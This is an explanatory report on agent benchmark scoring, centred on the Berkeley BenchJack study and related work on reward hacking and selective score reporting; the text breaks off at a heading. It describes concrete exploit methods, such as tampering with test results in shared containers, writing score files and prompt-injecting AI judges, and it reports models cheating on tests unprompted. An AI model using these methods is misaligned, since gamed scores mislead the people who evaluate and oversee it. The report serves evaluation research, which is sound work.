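# What the Berkeley benchmark-breaking results mean for AI companies' published scores and investor claims

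## How agent benchmarks work and where their scores are quoted

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of automatically scored tasks that researchers and companies use to compare AI agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its score is usually the percentage of tasks it completed. AI companies publish these scores when they launch a model, and journalists and customers repeat them. In April 2026, the journalist Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that software from a team at the University of California, Berkeley, had earned high or perfect scores on eight agent benchmarks without solving a single task. How much that matters depends on how a benchmark scores an agent's work and who relies on the score.

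### One task, from bug report to score

SWE-bench is among the most cited benchmarks for programming. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss its faults. They selected changes that the projects had accepted, that fixed a reported problem and that altered the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

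One task comes from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A user had reported that a function for laying out several charts failed when given 1 or 0 for a setting that switches shared axes on or off. The user expected the function to read the numbers as "true" and "false". A model attempting this task receives the user's report and the project's code from before the repair, but not the tests. Anthropic's model Claude 2 proposed changing two lines so that the function would also accept 1 and 0. Matplotlib's programmers had made a broader repair, which treats any value that is not text as true or false.

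A benchmark's evaluation harness is the software that sets up the tasks, runs the agent and computes the score. The harness then inserted Claude 2's change into the code and ran 40 tests. One test, which had failed before the change, checked whether the reported problem was fixed. The other 39 checked for damage to the rest of the library and had already passed before the repair. All 40 passed, so the task counted as solved, although the model's repair was narrower than the human one.

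Claude 2 did worse on a task from Astropy, a library for astronomers. A user had complained that the library could read commands in a certain type of data file only if they were in capital letters. Claude 2 replaced the capitals in the search pattern with lowercase letters, so the library would now reject the files it used to accept. The new test failed, and so did existing ones. The benchmark counts a task as solved only if every test passes. In this set-up, Claude 2 solved 110 of the 2,294 tasks, a score of 4.8%.

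The researchers gave Claude 2 the files that the human repair had changed, and it answered once, so it was not working as an agent here. An agent chooses its own steps. In Anthropic's account of a typical run by a later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent looked through the project's folders, wrote a short script that reproduced the bug, edited the code and ran the script again. It submitted its repair after 12 steps, and the tests passed. Other runs took more than a hundred steps. Because the agent could not see the tests, it often treated a failed attempt as a success.

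Other agent benchmarks follow the same plan with different tasks and different checks:

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that professional programmers had screened for clear bug reports and fair tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains.
- SWE-bench Pro also consists of real software engineering tasks from public GitHub projects, which the agent must solve without help, according to the news site The Decoder.
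- Terminal-Bench covers technical jobs at a command line, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives building a Linux kernel and training a machine-learning model as examples.
- WebArena consists of tasks in a web browser, with checks that can reach behind the page, for instance to see whether an order exists and not only a confirmation screen.
- OSWorld extends this to control of a whole computer, and its scoring scripts inspect files, settings and databases after the agent has finished.
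- GAIA consists of complex questions that call for both web search and reasoning, in the description of Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

### Harness and scaffold

The harness is part of the benchmark. The agent has its own software, called the scaffold, which gives the model tools, prompts and retries. A language model by itself only produces text, so the scaffold reads that text, runs the command it contains and returns the result to the model for the next step. Usage varies, and Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", so it is easy to confuse with the benchmark's harness.

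Small choices in a scaffold have large effects. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe one called SWE-Agent, which shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and checks its edits for errors. Some other scaffolds generate several repairs and pick the best. In their own tests, Brand and Denain found that some models often could not operate the tools on offer, and each such failure cost the model the task. Scores for the same model under two scaffolds can therefore lie far apart:

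| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SWE-bench Lite (300 easier tasks) | 2.7% | 28.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 33.2% | Brand and Denain |
| Claude 3.7 | SWE-bench Verified | 62.3% | 70.2% | Brand and Denain |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 57.6% | Brand and Denain |

The two DeepSeek figures came from different testers as well as different scaffolds. Brand and Denain measured the lower one, and DeepSeek reported the higher one.

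A gap of a few points between two companies' models may therefore come from the scaffolds. Few comparisons use the same scaffold for every model. Kapoor and colleagues looked at earlier results for a list of well-known models on nine benchmarks, and found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of the models with the same scaffold. The default view of SWE-bench's official leaderboard now compares all models in the same simple environment. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it can understate the ability of a model whose developer trained it to work with a different scaffold.

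The number of attempts matters too, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If an agent solves a task 75% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. A programmer who can discard bad drafts may care about the 98% figure, but an airline whose agent changes customers' bookings needs the 42% figure.

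### How a score can mislead

A percentage score can misrepresent what an agent can do even when the scaffold and the number of attempts are reported. This can happen for different reasons, which require different remedies.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model might repair Matplotlib because it remembers the published repair. The repair would be real and pass the tests, but it would be weak evidence of how the model would handle a company's private code. SWE-bench is vulnerable to contamination because all its tasks are public. Jimenez and colleagues found few signs of it in 2023, when Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the tasks from before that year and 4.23% of the later ones, but the models they checked solved very few tasks at all. Brand and Denain consider it safe to assume that newer models have trained on the projects,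 the bug reports and the repairs. Half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.

Faulty tests can push a score in either direction. In one SWE-bench task, a user reported that the scikit-learn library ignored a certain setting. The hidden test required the repaired code to issue a warning in the exact words the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see, so a sensible repair would fail. OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 tasks, and they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. After a strict clean-up produced SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2%. Part of the rise may reflect an easier mix of tasks, though scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

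Tests can also be too lax and accept a wrong repair. Buntz reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified early in 2026 after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited. Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5 to 10% of the whole set was invalid, but they were mainly looking for unclear reports and overly strict tests. By their estimate, an agent that solved every valid task and no others would score 90 to 95%. A table that the trade magazine R&D World (2026) compiled in June from company documents lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 model at 95.5%. If the estimate is right, the model passed some tasks that a capable programmer could not be expected to pass from the bug report alone. Lucky guesses or memory of the published repairs could explain that.

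Reward hacking means getting a high score without performing the intended task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the Berkeley team's paper, treats it as a weakness in how benchmarks are built. In the Matplotlib example, a reward-hacking agent would leave the bug unfixed and interfere with the scoring so that the harness recorded 40 passes. Looking up the answer during the test also counts. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched for the benchmark on a public website and took the answer from there. Fresh tasks are a good defence against contamination, but they do not stop an agent from altering its recorded results. Better-written tests do not stop it either if the agent can control what they report.

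### From the test run to the investor

The company that sells a model usually produces the model's published score. Its engineers install the benchmark, choose a scaffold, run the model and count the passes. Anthropic, for example, designed a scaffold specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran SWE-bench Verified itself, using tasks and tests that outsiders had written. It reported a score of 49%, against a previous best of 45%.

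The company then publishes the results in a table in its launch announcement. Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, included Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark in which agents plan and carry out a scientific investigation at a command line. According to a walk-through by the software vendor Vellum, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, compared with 29.0% for Claude Opus 5, 24.7% for the older Fable 5 and 22.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Vellum says the Fable 5 result was obtained "on Anthropic's setup", so here too the seller ran the test. The standard error, a measure of the chance variation in a score, was 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model. Fable 5.1's lead of more than 23 points is far too large to be due to chance, though the order of the other three models could well be.

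The press picks up such tables quickly. When Anthropic launched the next version, Fable 5.2, on November 9, 2026, its first post on X appeared at 19:04 UTC and a table of fourteen benchmarks followed thirty seconds later, according to the blogger Vonk (2026) in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*. By 19:55 the news site VentureBeat had published *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), which credited the models with new high scores on "third-party benchmarks". Third parties had built these benchmarks but had not necessarily run them. Journalists do not have time to repeat the tests on launch day. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 took an average of 44 minutes per task when the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ran it, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

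Details can get lost when publications repeat benchmark scores. R&D World's June table compares Anthropic's models with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the Anthropic figures come from Anthropic's documents and the GPT-5.5 figures from OpenAI's launch materials. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 has 83.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 has 82.7%. The table notes that GPT-5.5 ran with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold. Changing the scaffold can affect a score by far more than 0.7 points, so the row cannot establish which model is better. Publications can also attribute the same score to different models. R&D World gives a SWE-bench Pro score of 80.3% to Mythos 5 and 80.0% to Fable 5, while The Decoder gives the 80.3% to Fable 5.

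Engineers use benchmark scores to decide which model to deploy, Buntz writes, but buyers can also consider other information, such as speed and price. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, ranked Fable 5.2 first of 74 models but found it among the slowest and most expensive, at about $26.54 per task. Price can matter more than rank. Kapoor and colleagues found that OpenAI's small o4-mini model and the larger GPT-5 both scored 30% on a benchmark of scientific data analysis, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

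Buntz writes that investors use benchmark scores to justify valuations, but does not name an investor who has done so. Wang and colleagues at Berkeley mention investment only in passing, as one of the decisions that benchmarks guide.

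## What the Berkeley team tested and found

The Berkeley team, led by doctoral student Hao Wang, published a blog post in April 2026 on eight agent benchmarks. A paper in May covered ten, a partly different set, and described BenchJack, a tool that had attacked them automatically. The basic experiment was the same both times. The team ran each benchmark with an exploit agent in place of a real AI agent and recorded the score. An exploit agent is a program designed only to earn the highest score without solving any task.

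### The April results

The exploit agent scored about 98% on GAIA, the set of research questions, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests control of a whole computer, Buntz reported on April 22 in the trade magazine R&D World. The article's headline and a chart caption give 100% for all six of the other benchmarks, while in the text Buntz gives 100% for five and "roughly 100 percent" for the sixth. The difference is probably due to rounding and doesn't change the finding. Buntz does not name the six benchmarks in the text.

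The researchers blamed the results more on poor isolation between agents and scoring software than on individual bugs. Wang told Buntz that traditional software projects had separate stages for designing a system, and that "a lot of current agent benchmarks ignore those stages entirely". This criticism applies to the harnesses, and the tasks may still be good.

### Eight classes of flaw

For the May paper, Wang and colleagues began with published cases of reward hacking and looked for the weakness that had made each one possible. They sorted these weaknesses into eight classes, and the benchmarks they went on to audit supply an example of each:

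- An isolation failure means that the agent and the harness share an environment, so the agent can tamper with the scoring. In SkillsBench, a test of coding skills, the agent has full administrator rights in the same container (a sealed-off software workspace) where the harness later checks its work.
- Answers shipped with the test are solutions that the agent can reach during a run. The makers of NetArena, a benchmark about managing computer networks, put 5,000 questions and their answers in a public code repository.
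- Code execution in the evaluator occurs when the harness runs text from the agent as if it were part of its own program. In AgentBench's database tasks, an agent could submit an "answer" that changed how the harness compared answers.
- Prompt injection affects benchmarks in which a language model acts as judge. On some WebArena tasks, the agent's answer goes into the judge's instructions with nothing to mark it off, so an answer phrased as an instruction can sway the verdict.
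- Weak string matching means that the harness accepts too wide a range of text. Many WebArena tasks require only that the answer contain a certain word or number, and a long list of possible answers can satisfy that.
- An evaluation logic gap is a route through the scoring that skips the real check. In MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, an entry that caused an error in the scoring program did not count as a failure.
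- Trusting untrusted output means accepting results that the agent could have altered. In FrontierSWE, which has 17 very long programming tasks, the harness takes the final score from a file that the agent is able to write.
- Excessive permissions are powers that the tasks do not require. AgentBench gave one of its components control over the host computer's containers. The team's exploit only changed scores, but the same weakness would have let it take over the machine.

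The classes overlap. An agent that writes its own score into FrontierSWE's file exploits both a shared environment and a harness that accepts whatever the file contains. Some flaws do harm only in combination with another. Internet access, for example, gives an agent unfair help only if something useful is online. MLE-bench's makers had derived its hidden answers from public competition data by a repeatable procedure, so internet access let an agent download the data and reconstruct the answers.

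Wang and colleagues checked by hand that their eight classes of weakness covered every incident they had reviewed. They accept that new types of benchmark may have weaknesses that fit none of these classes. The classes also became the basis of a checklist for benchmark designers.

### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

Wang and colleagues argue that checking every new benchmark by hand would take too long, because new ones appear every month and each has its own harness. BenchJack therefore directs an existing AI coding agent through a three-stage audit. In the reported experiments, the agent was Anthropic's Claude Code.

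In the reconnaissance stage, BenchJack sets up the benchmark and reads its code. It finds the program that starts a test run, the scoring functions and the task definitions, and it traces each point where the agent's output reaches the harness. It also lists all the tasks so that it can later match each flaw to the tasks it affects.

BenchJack next scans for each of the eight classes of flaw in turn. For every flaw it reports, it must cite the place in the code and rate the severity. Conventional code-scanning programs help find simple patterns, such as a harness that executes text it has received, but they are much less useful for logic errors, which the coding agent has to find by reading the code.

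In the final stage, exploit construction, BenchJack writes an attack and runs it against the benchmark. It then examines the tasks the attack failed and revises the attack until it can find no way to raise the score. A separate check compares the attack with the team's rules, and BenchJack records only the tasks the attack passed. This stage makes the audit convincing. A list of suspected flaws may contain false alarms, and an outsider would need to study the code to find them. It is much easier to verify that a program scored 500 out of 500 without repairing anything.

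Anyone who runs a benchmark on their own computer can edit the scoring code or make up a number. Wang and colleagues regard that as cheating by the tester, which reveals nothing about the benchmark, so their rules excluded it. Each exploit had to start the benchmark through its official entry point, leave the benchmark's code untouched before the run, and use the default scaffold or a minimal one. It could use only information and actions available to a model under test, and it could not depend on a mistake by the person running the test.

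Where a benchmark came with a working scaffold, BenchJack kept it and replaced the language model with a program that returned prepared replies, so no model was reasoning about the tasks in those runs.

BenchJack applied the rules more strictly in some cases than in others. In the WebArena attack, one program replaced both the agent's model and the AI judge, and it declared the agent's answers correct. A substitute website supplied the page contents that some tasks checked for. A model under test would not normally control the judge or the website, so WebArena's perfect hack rate probably overstates what a model could achieve by itself. This objection does not apply to the 335 of 812 tasks where the harness only compares text, because the agent could pass those by reading the answers stored on the same computer.

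A smaller problem is that the MLE-bench exploit downloaded the public competition data, even though BenchJack's instructions forbid cheating by downloading files. But agents in an ordinary MLE-bench run have the same internet access, so a real model could have done this too.

The team has published BenchJack, including a version that users can load into a coding agent they already have. Benchmark makers can run it before release, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that others could use it to inflate scores on public leaderboards.

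### Results on ten benchmarks

BenchJack produced a working exploit for every benchmark in the May study. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for each one. The hack rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks that the exploit passed without solving them.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks passed | Hack rate | Main flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 500 of 500 | 100% | Trusting untrusted output |
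| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing software | 731 of 731 | 100% | Isolation failure; trusting untrusted output |
| FrontierSWE | Long programming projects | 17 of 17 | 100% | Isolation failure; trusting untrusted output |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 241 of 241 | 100% | Isolation failure |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 369 of 369 | 100% | Trusting untrusted output |
| WebArena | Using websites | 812 of 812 | 100% | Answers shipped with the test; weak string matching |
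| NetArena | Managing networks | 5,000 of 5,030 | 99.4% | Code execution in the evaluator |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 74 of 75 | 98.7% | Answers shipped with the test; evaluation logic gap |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 79 of 88 | 89.8% | Isolation failure |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 300 of 903 | 33.2% | Code execution in the evaluator |

Wang and colleagues summarise the results as near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, with only AgentBench below 90%, but by their own count SkillsBench is also just below 90%. The exploit missed nine SkillsBench tasks because container files failed to load, which does not suggest that the scoring of those tasks was safer. The paper also gives inconsistent task counts for Terminal-Bench, 241 in the detailed results and 89 in the overview, but the exploit passed every task it was run on.

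The results on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro bear most directly on the score tables companies publish when they launch models. OpenAI has recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro because the older benchmark's tasks had increasingly appeared in models' training data. The exploit passed every task on both benchmarks, so switching to newer tasks did not protect against it.

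### Why a few flaws expose almost every task

BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in the ten benchmarks. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, because each task has its own instructions and check, while one harness runs all the tasks.

SWE-bench Verified's harness runs the tests in the same container as the agent's changes and accepts whatever results come out. The exploit submitted the same change for all 500 tasks, which made the tests report success whatever state the code was in. The change did not depend on the bug report or the project. An honest agent would have to understand 500 different problems to get the same score. SWE-bench Pro's projects use several programming languages, so the exploit needed a few variants, but these worked on all 731 tasks.

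A flaw in one task's own check has a much smaller effect. If the test for a particular bug is too lax, an agent may pass that task with a wrong fix, but this doesn't help it pass other tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, one task is worth 0.2 percentage points.

The number of flaws in a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable it is. Isolation failures were relatively few, but each tended to expose every task at once, and they were among the main flaws in four of the ten benchmarks. Trusting untrusted output was more common and was also among the main flaws in four benchmarks. Code execution and evaluation logic gaps were also numerous, but they usually required a separate attack on each task. A benchmark's developers could fix dozens of single-task flaws and barely change the hack rate if one flaw in the shared harness remained.

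In OSWorld, a flaw in one task let an agent overwrite the scores of all the remaining tasks. The harness for that task executed text from the computer under the agent's control, so an agent could run its own code on the separate computer that did the grading. For about 300 tasks, the grader also relied on files or other results from the agent's computer, which an agent could fake without doing the work. Another 30 tasks gave full marks to an agent that declared them impossible, without requiring a reason. Together, these methods produced a hack rate of 100%, compared with the 73% that Buntz had reported in April.

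AgentBench held up better because its tasks are more varied. The attack on the scoring of its database questions passed all 300 of them, but none of the 603 tasks of the other four types. The lower hack rate does not mean that those 603 tasks were secure, because after the team repaired the flaws it knew of, BenchJack found a different attack that passed 135 tasks of another type.

### What a hack rate measures

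A hack rate measures how far someone can cheat a benchmark. If it is 100%, readers cannot tell from the score alone whether an agent solved every task or a program solved none. The experiment did not measure how often any released model had cheated. Wang and colleagues say they did not show that leading models use these exploits in normal test runs, and that models might find some of the exploits hard to construct. They are concerned because several earlier reports describe models that hacked tests without being told to.

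An ordinary test run differs from an audit in two ways. BenchJack had instructions to attack the benchmark, whereas a model under test has instructions to repair a bug or book a flight. BenchJack had also read all of the benchmark's code before it began, but a model under test may never see the scoring software. The exploits used only moves that were supposed to be open to such a model, though it might lack the information needed to identify which moves would change its score.

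In the audits, Claude Code, a commercial product, found the flaws and wrote the attacks with BenchJack's guidance and little human help. A model of similar ability could probably do the same if it had access to the code and a reason to look for a shortcut. A hack rate does not show how often this happens in the tests that companies report.

For the same reason, nobody can use a hack rate to correct a published score. If a company reports 80% on a benchmark with a hack rate of 100%, its model may have legitimately solved all of the tasks it passed or, in principle, none of them. Subtracting the hack rate from the score would be meaningless, because the hack rate describes a different program built for a different purpose. To find out what the company's model did, someone would have to examine the transcripts, the full records of its actions during the test.

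### The link to press releases and valuations

Buntz makes the remark about investors and valuations in the article's opening, and also writes there that companies cite benchmark numbers in press releases. Buntz gives no example of either, and mentions no fundraising document or share price that depended on a score. The article's interview with Wang is about how software is designed and how programmers are trained.

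Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) also observe, in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, that developers now establish and compare their models' abilities mainly in press releases and company blog posts, rather than in peer-reviewed papers as they once did, and highlight results on benchmarks of their choice. OpenAI writes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark had become a standard metric in the launches of leading models. BenchJack's exploit passed every task on SWE-bench Verified, so the weakness affects a score that companies have widely advertised.

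## The case for distrusting scores until the benchmark has been attacked

Critics use the Berkeley results to argue that nobody should trust a published score until someone has tried to break the benchmark behind it. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent can get a perfect score without solving a task, so a score alone does not show ability.
2. Models that companies train to raise scores can find such shortcuts without any instruction to cheat.
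3. Companies gain from high scores and choose which ones to publish.
4. The burden of proof therefore lies with the company that publishes a score.

Wang and colleagues write that people who rely on scores have "no principled way to distinguish" problem-solving from exploitation, and that benchmarks must be secure by design. The point about companies' incentives comes from older criticism.

Some readers drew a stronger conclusion, including the blogger hrbrmstr (2026), who wrote in *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks* that the Berkeley team had shown that the scores measure "well, nothing". The evidence for the four steps much better supports the more modest conclusion that a score needs supporting evidence before anyone relies on it.

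### Perfect scores with nothing solved

*The Certainty Bound* (2026) summarises the philosopher Deborah Mayo's view that a hypothesis passes a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed an error if there were one. A benchmark run tests the hypothesis that an agent can do the tasks. If an agent that could not do them would have got the same score, the run was not a severe test.

Researchers had found benchmarks that failed this standard well before April 2026. In July 2025, Zhu, Jin and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It checks whether only an agent with the ability being tested can complete a task, and whether a pass means the agent completed it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven failed the first check, seven failed the second, and all ten had shortcomings in how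 their makers reported results. In a blog post, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, the team counted severe problems in eight of the ten.

One example came from WebArena, the set of browser tasks. A task asked how long a route would take, and an agent answered "45 + 8 minutes". The correct answer was 63 minutes, but the AI model acting as judge marked the agent's answer correct. Other faults had larger effects on scores:

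| Benchmark | Fault | Effect that Zhu and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents could overwrite the tests | A score of 100% was possible with nothing solved |
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing counted as success on impossible requests | An agent that did nothing scored 38% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests covered too few cases | Scores for correct code were about 31 points too high |
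| WebArena (websites) | Loose text matching and an unreliable AI judge | Scores were 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (computer use) | Websites had changed since the tasks were written | One agent's score on browser tasks was 28 points too low |

The agent that did nothing on τ-bench beat one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The OSWorld result shows that a faulty benchmark can also make an agent look worse than it is.

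Such faults had already affected a company's claims. In the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Kang (2025), who co-wrote the checklist, cited Sakana AI, a start-up that had used KernelBench to test code written by its AI system. Kang said 31% of the programs that KernelBench had graded as correct were wrong.

The SWE-Lancer result had already shown that an agent could get a perfect score without solving anything. The Berkeley team then showed this more broadly, with working exploits for ten benchmarks that in most cases covered every task. Zhu and colleagues had mainly inspected benchmarks by hand, then run experiments on particular faults. Four benchmarks appear in both studies, including WebArena, where the 2025 study found that certain grading mistakes caused an error of a few points, while the deliberate attack in the 2026 study passed every task.

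This part of the argument is weakest where it relies on a deliberate attack, because BenchJack had read the scoring code. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested how often models could cheat when they saw each task's instructions but not the code that checked their work. The researchers gave three leading models 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told them to pass by a shortcut. A separate AI judge threw out the honest solutions. On 323 tasks, or 16%, at least one attempt passed by cheating. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the models cheated successfully on 13 of 89 tasks, or 15%, whereas BenchJack's exploit passed every Terminal-Bench task.

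On one KernelBench task, attackers who could read the scoring code found a way to make a program appear more than 90,000 times faster than it was. They found it twice, while no attacker found it in 49 attempts without the code.

The success rate can be higher than 16%. In another experiment by Zhong and colleagues, 39% of attacks by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded across 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, again without the scoring code. Newer models are more capable, and a model might have seen a public benchmark's code during training. The argument's first step is therefore right about what is possible, but the near-perfect hack rates exaggerate what a model could do in an ordinary test.

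### Shortcuts without instructions

Zhong and colleagues told their models to cheat, but the effect on a published score depends on how often a model cheats without being told to.

How much cheating inflates a score depends on how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent can honestly solve a share *a* of the tasks and successfully cheats on a share *h* of the rest. The Berkeley hack rates cannot be used as values for *h*. The agent's score is *S* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*, so its honest score is *a* = (*S* − *h*)/(1 − *h*). If the published score is 80%, the honest score is 79.8% when *h* is 1%, 76.5% when *h* is 15%, and 60% when *h* is 50%. It reaches zero only when *h* is 80%.

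There is some evidence that training affects this behaviour. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%. As the critics would expect, the rate was higher, at 13.9%, for R1-Zero, which had undergone additional reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results).

Models can also come across shortcuts during ordinary work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the agent's instructions do not mention evaluation or oversight. The agent may find a scoring script or a data file while exploring its workspace, and the benchmark records whether it exploits what it finds. Testers have caught commercial models cheating in other evaluations too.

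These rates do not transfer easily to the benchmarks that companies advertise. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the DeepSeek comparison as suggestive evidence about one family of models, and warns that rates from other tests depend on the task and the scaffold. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) accepts that cheating alone can produce near-perfect scores on some major benchmarks, but says researchers have limited ability to measure reward hacking across models and tasks. Models can evidently find shortcuts without being told to cheat, but an outsider who sees only a score of 80% on SWE-bench Pro has no good estimate of *h*.

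### Choosing which scores to publish

Criticism of companies' incentives has a longer history. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies from 2014 to 2024 for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, more than half of them from 2023 or later. The studies described benchmarks as part of how companies market themselves to customers and investors, and one identified an "incentive mismatch" between careful evaluation and the publication of new models.

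The review also explains why selective reporting is hard to detect. Small changes to a prompt or its format can alter a score, and outsiders often lack the materials to repeat the test. In one study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, only four included scripts for replicating the results. In another, only nine of 30 models came with a report on contamination.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of selective publication. It is about Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. Chatbot Arena has no automatic harness to attack, so the problem Singh and colleagues described is separate from the one the Berkeley team found.

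Singh and colleagues reported that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish a score for only one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Because every score includes some luck, the highest of several scores will be higher on average than a single score, even if all the versions are identical. The researchers demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

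Meta's public entry was a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters, and it differed substantially from the model Meta released. Chatbot Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as later saying that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

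LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, disputed much of the study. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it said that any company could test models privately under a policy public since March 2024. It also noted that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions added about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappeared as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but they reported about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, figures that are hard to reconcile.

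*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the Arena's side, argues that a company that tests ten different versions and releases the best is using the benchmark properly, because it has found a better model. Only the part of the gain that comes from luck is misleading. The note addresses the size of the error well, but Willison objected that the operators' public reply avoided the main issue, that companies could keep their other scores unpublished. Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they disclosed this.

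Companies can also publish results only on the benchmarks where a model does well, as *GardenBench* (2026) describes. But a missing score does not prove that a company is hiding a bad result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU and MATH-500, two older tests. The strongest models do so well on these tests that the results no longer separate them. Cost or marketing strategy could also explain an omission.

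If selective reporting had a large effect across the industry, models should look stronger on the benchmarks companies publicise than on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups and found no statistically significant difference that would point to gaming. The test was coarse, because it counted a benchmark as publicised if any of eight companies had ever reported a score on it, and it could easily miss a single case such as Llama 4. Google DeepMind funded the work. Companies clearly have the motive and the opportunity to select results, and Meta did so, but the evidence does not show that selection explains most published scores.

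### Where the burden of proof lies

Scores would mean nothing only if models cheated so often that honest work contributed little to their results. None of the evidence above shows this, and some of it suggests otherwise. Zhu and colleagues report that when researchers strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions changed, so most stayed the same. That exercise dealt with lax tests and would not have caught an attack on the harness, but a ranking that carried no information would be unlikely to stay so stable.

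A reader who sees only a percentage cannot rule out cheating or lucky selection. The company is much better placed to do so, because it chose the scaffold and the number of attempts and usually has the transcripts. So it is reasonable to ask the company for evidence, even if most companies are honest.

The demand that someone first attack the benchmark is less convincing. A failed attack shows only that one attacker found no exploit, and a stronger model may find one later. But evidence about the run itself can support a score even when the benchmark has known flaws.

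*OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks published in November, shows that such evidence can be gathered. AI reviewers read every trial, and people checked each suspected exploit against the agent's commands, the instructions and the grader. *OWE-Bench* counts an exploit attempt only if the agent acted on it and the commands made its purpose clear. It lists the attempts, along with eleven borderline cases it did not count, so that outsiders can disagree with its decisions.

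## The case that published scores still carry information

Published scores can still be informative even if all the Berkeley results are correct. A model that cheated on everything would be easy to notice, and AI models have done difficult work outside benchmarks. A comparison between two models can also be right when both scores are too high, but only if the models cheat at similar rates. This last argument matters most to anyone choosing between companies.

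### A flaw is not evidence of cheating

The fact that a burglar could pick a lock does not mean that anyone has. 

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between scanning a benchmark for the shortcuts it permits, as BenchJack does, and reading transcripts to see which ones models took.

Models can earn scores without cheating even on a benchmark that allows it. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Poolside says that agents could cheat on all four agent benchmarks it used by finding the answers on the web or in leaked records of earlier code changes. Poolside removed the leaked records, ran its models, then checked the transcripts with an AI judge and by hand. It found no significant reward hacking. But because Poolside had removed the leaked records first and was checking its own models,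 the example shows only that runs without cheating are possible on such benchmarks.

### Wholesale cheating would be visible

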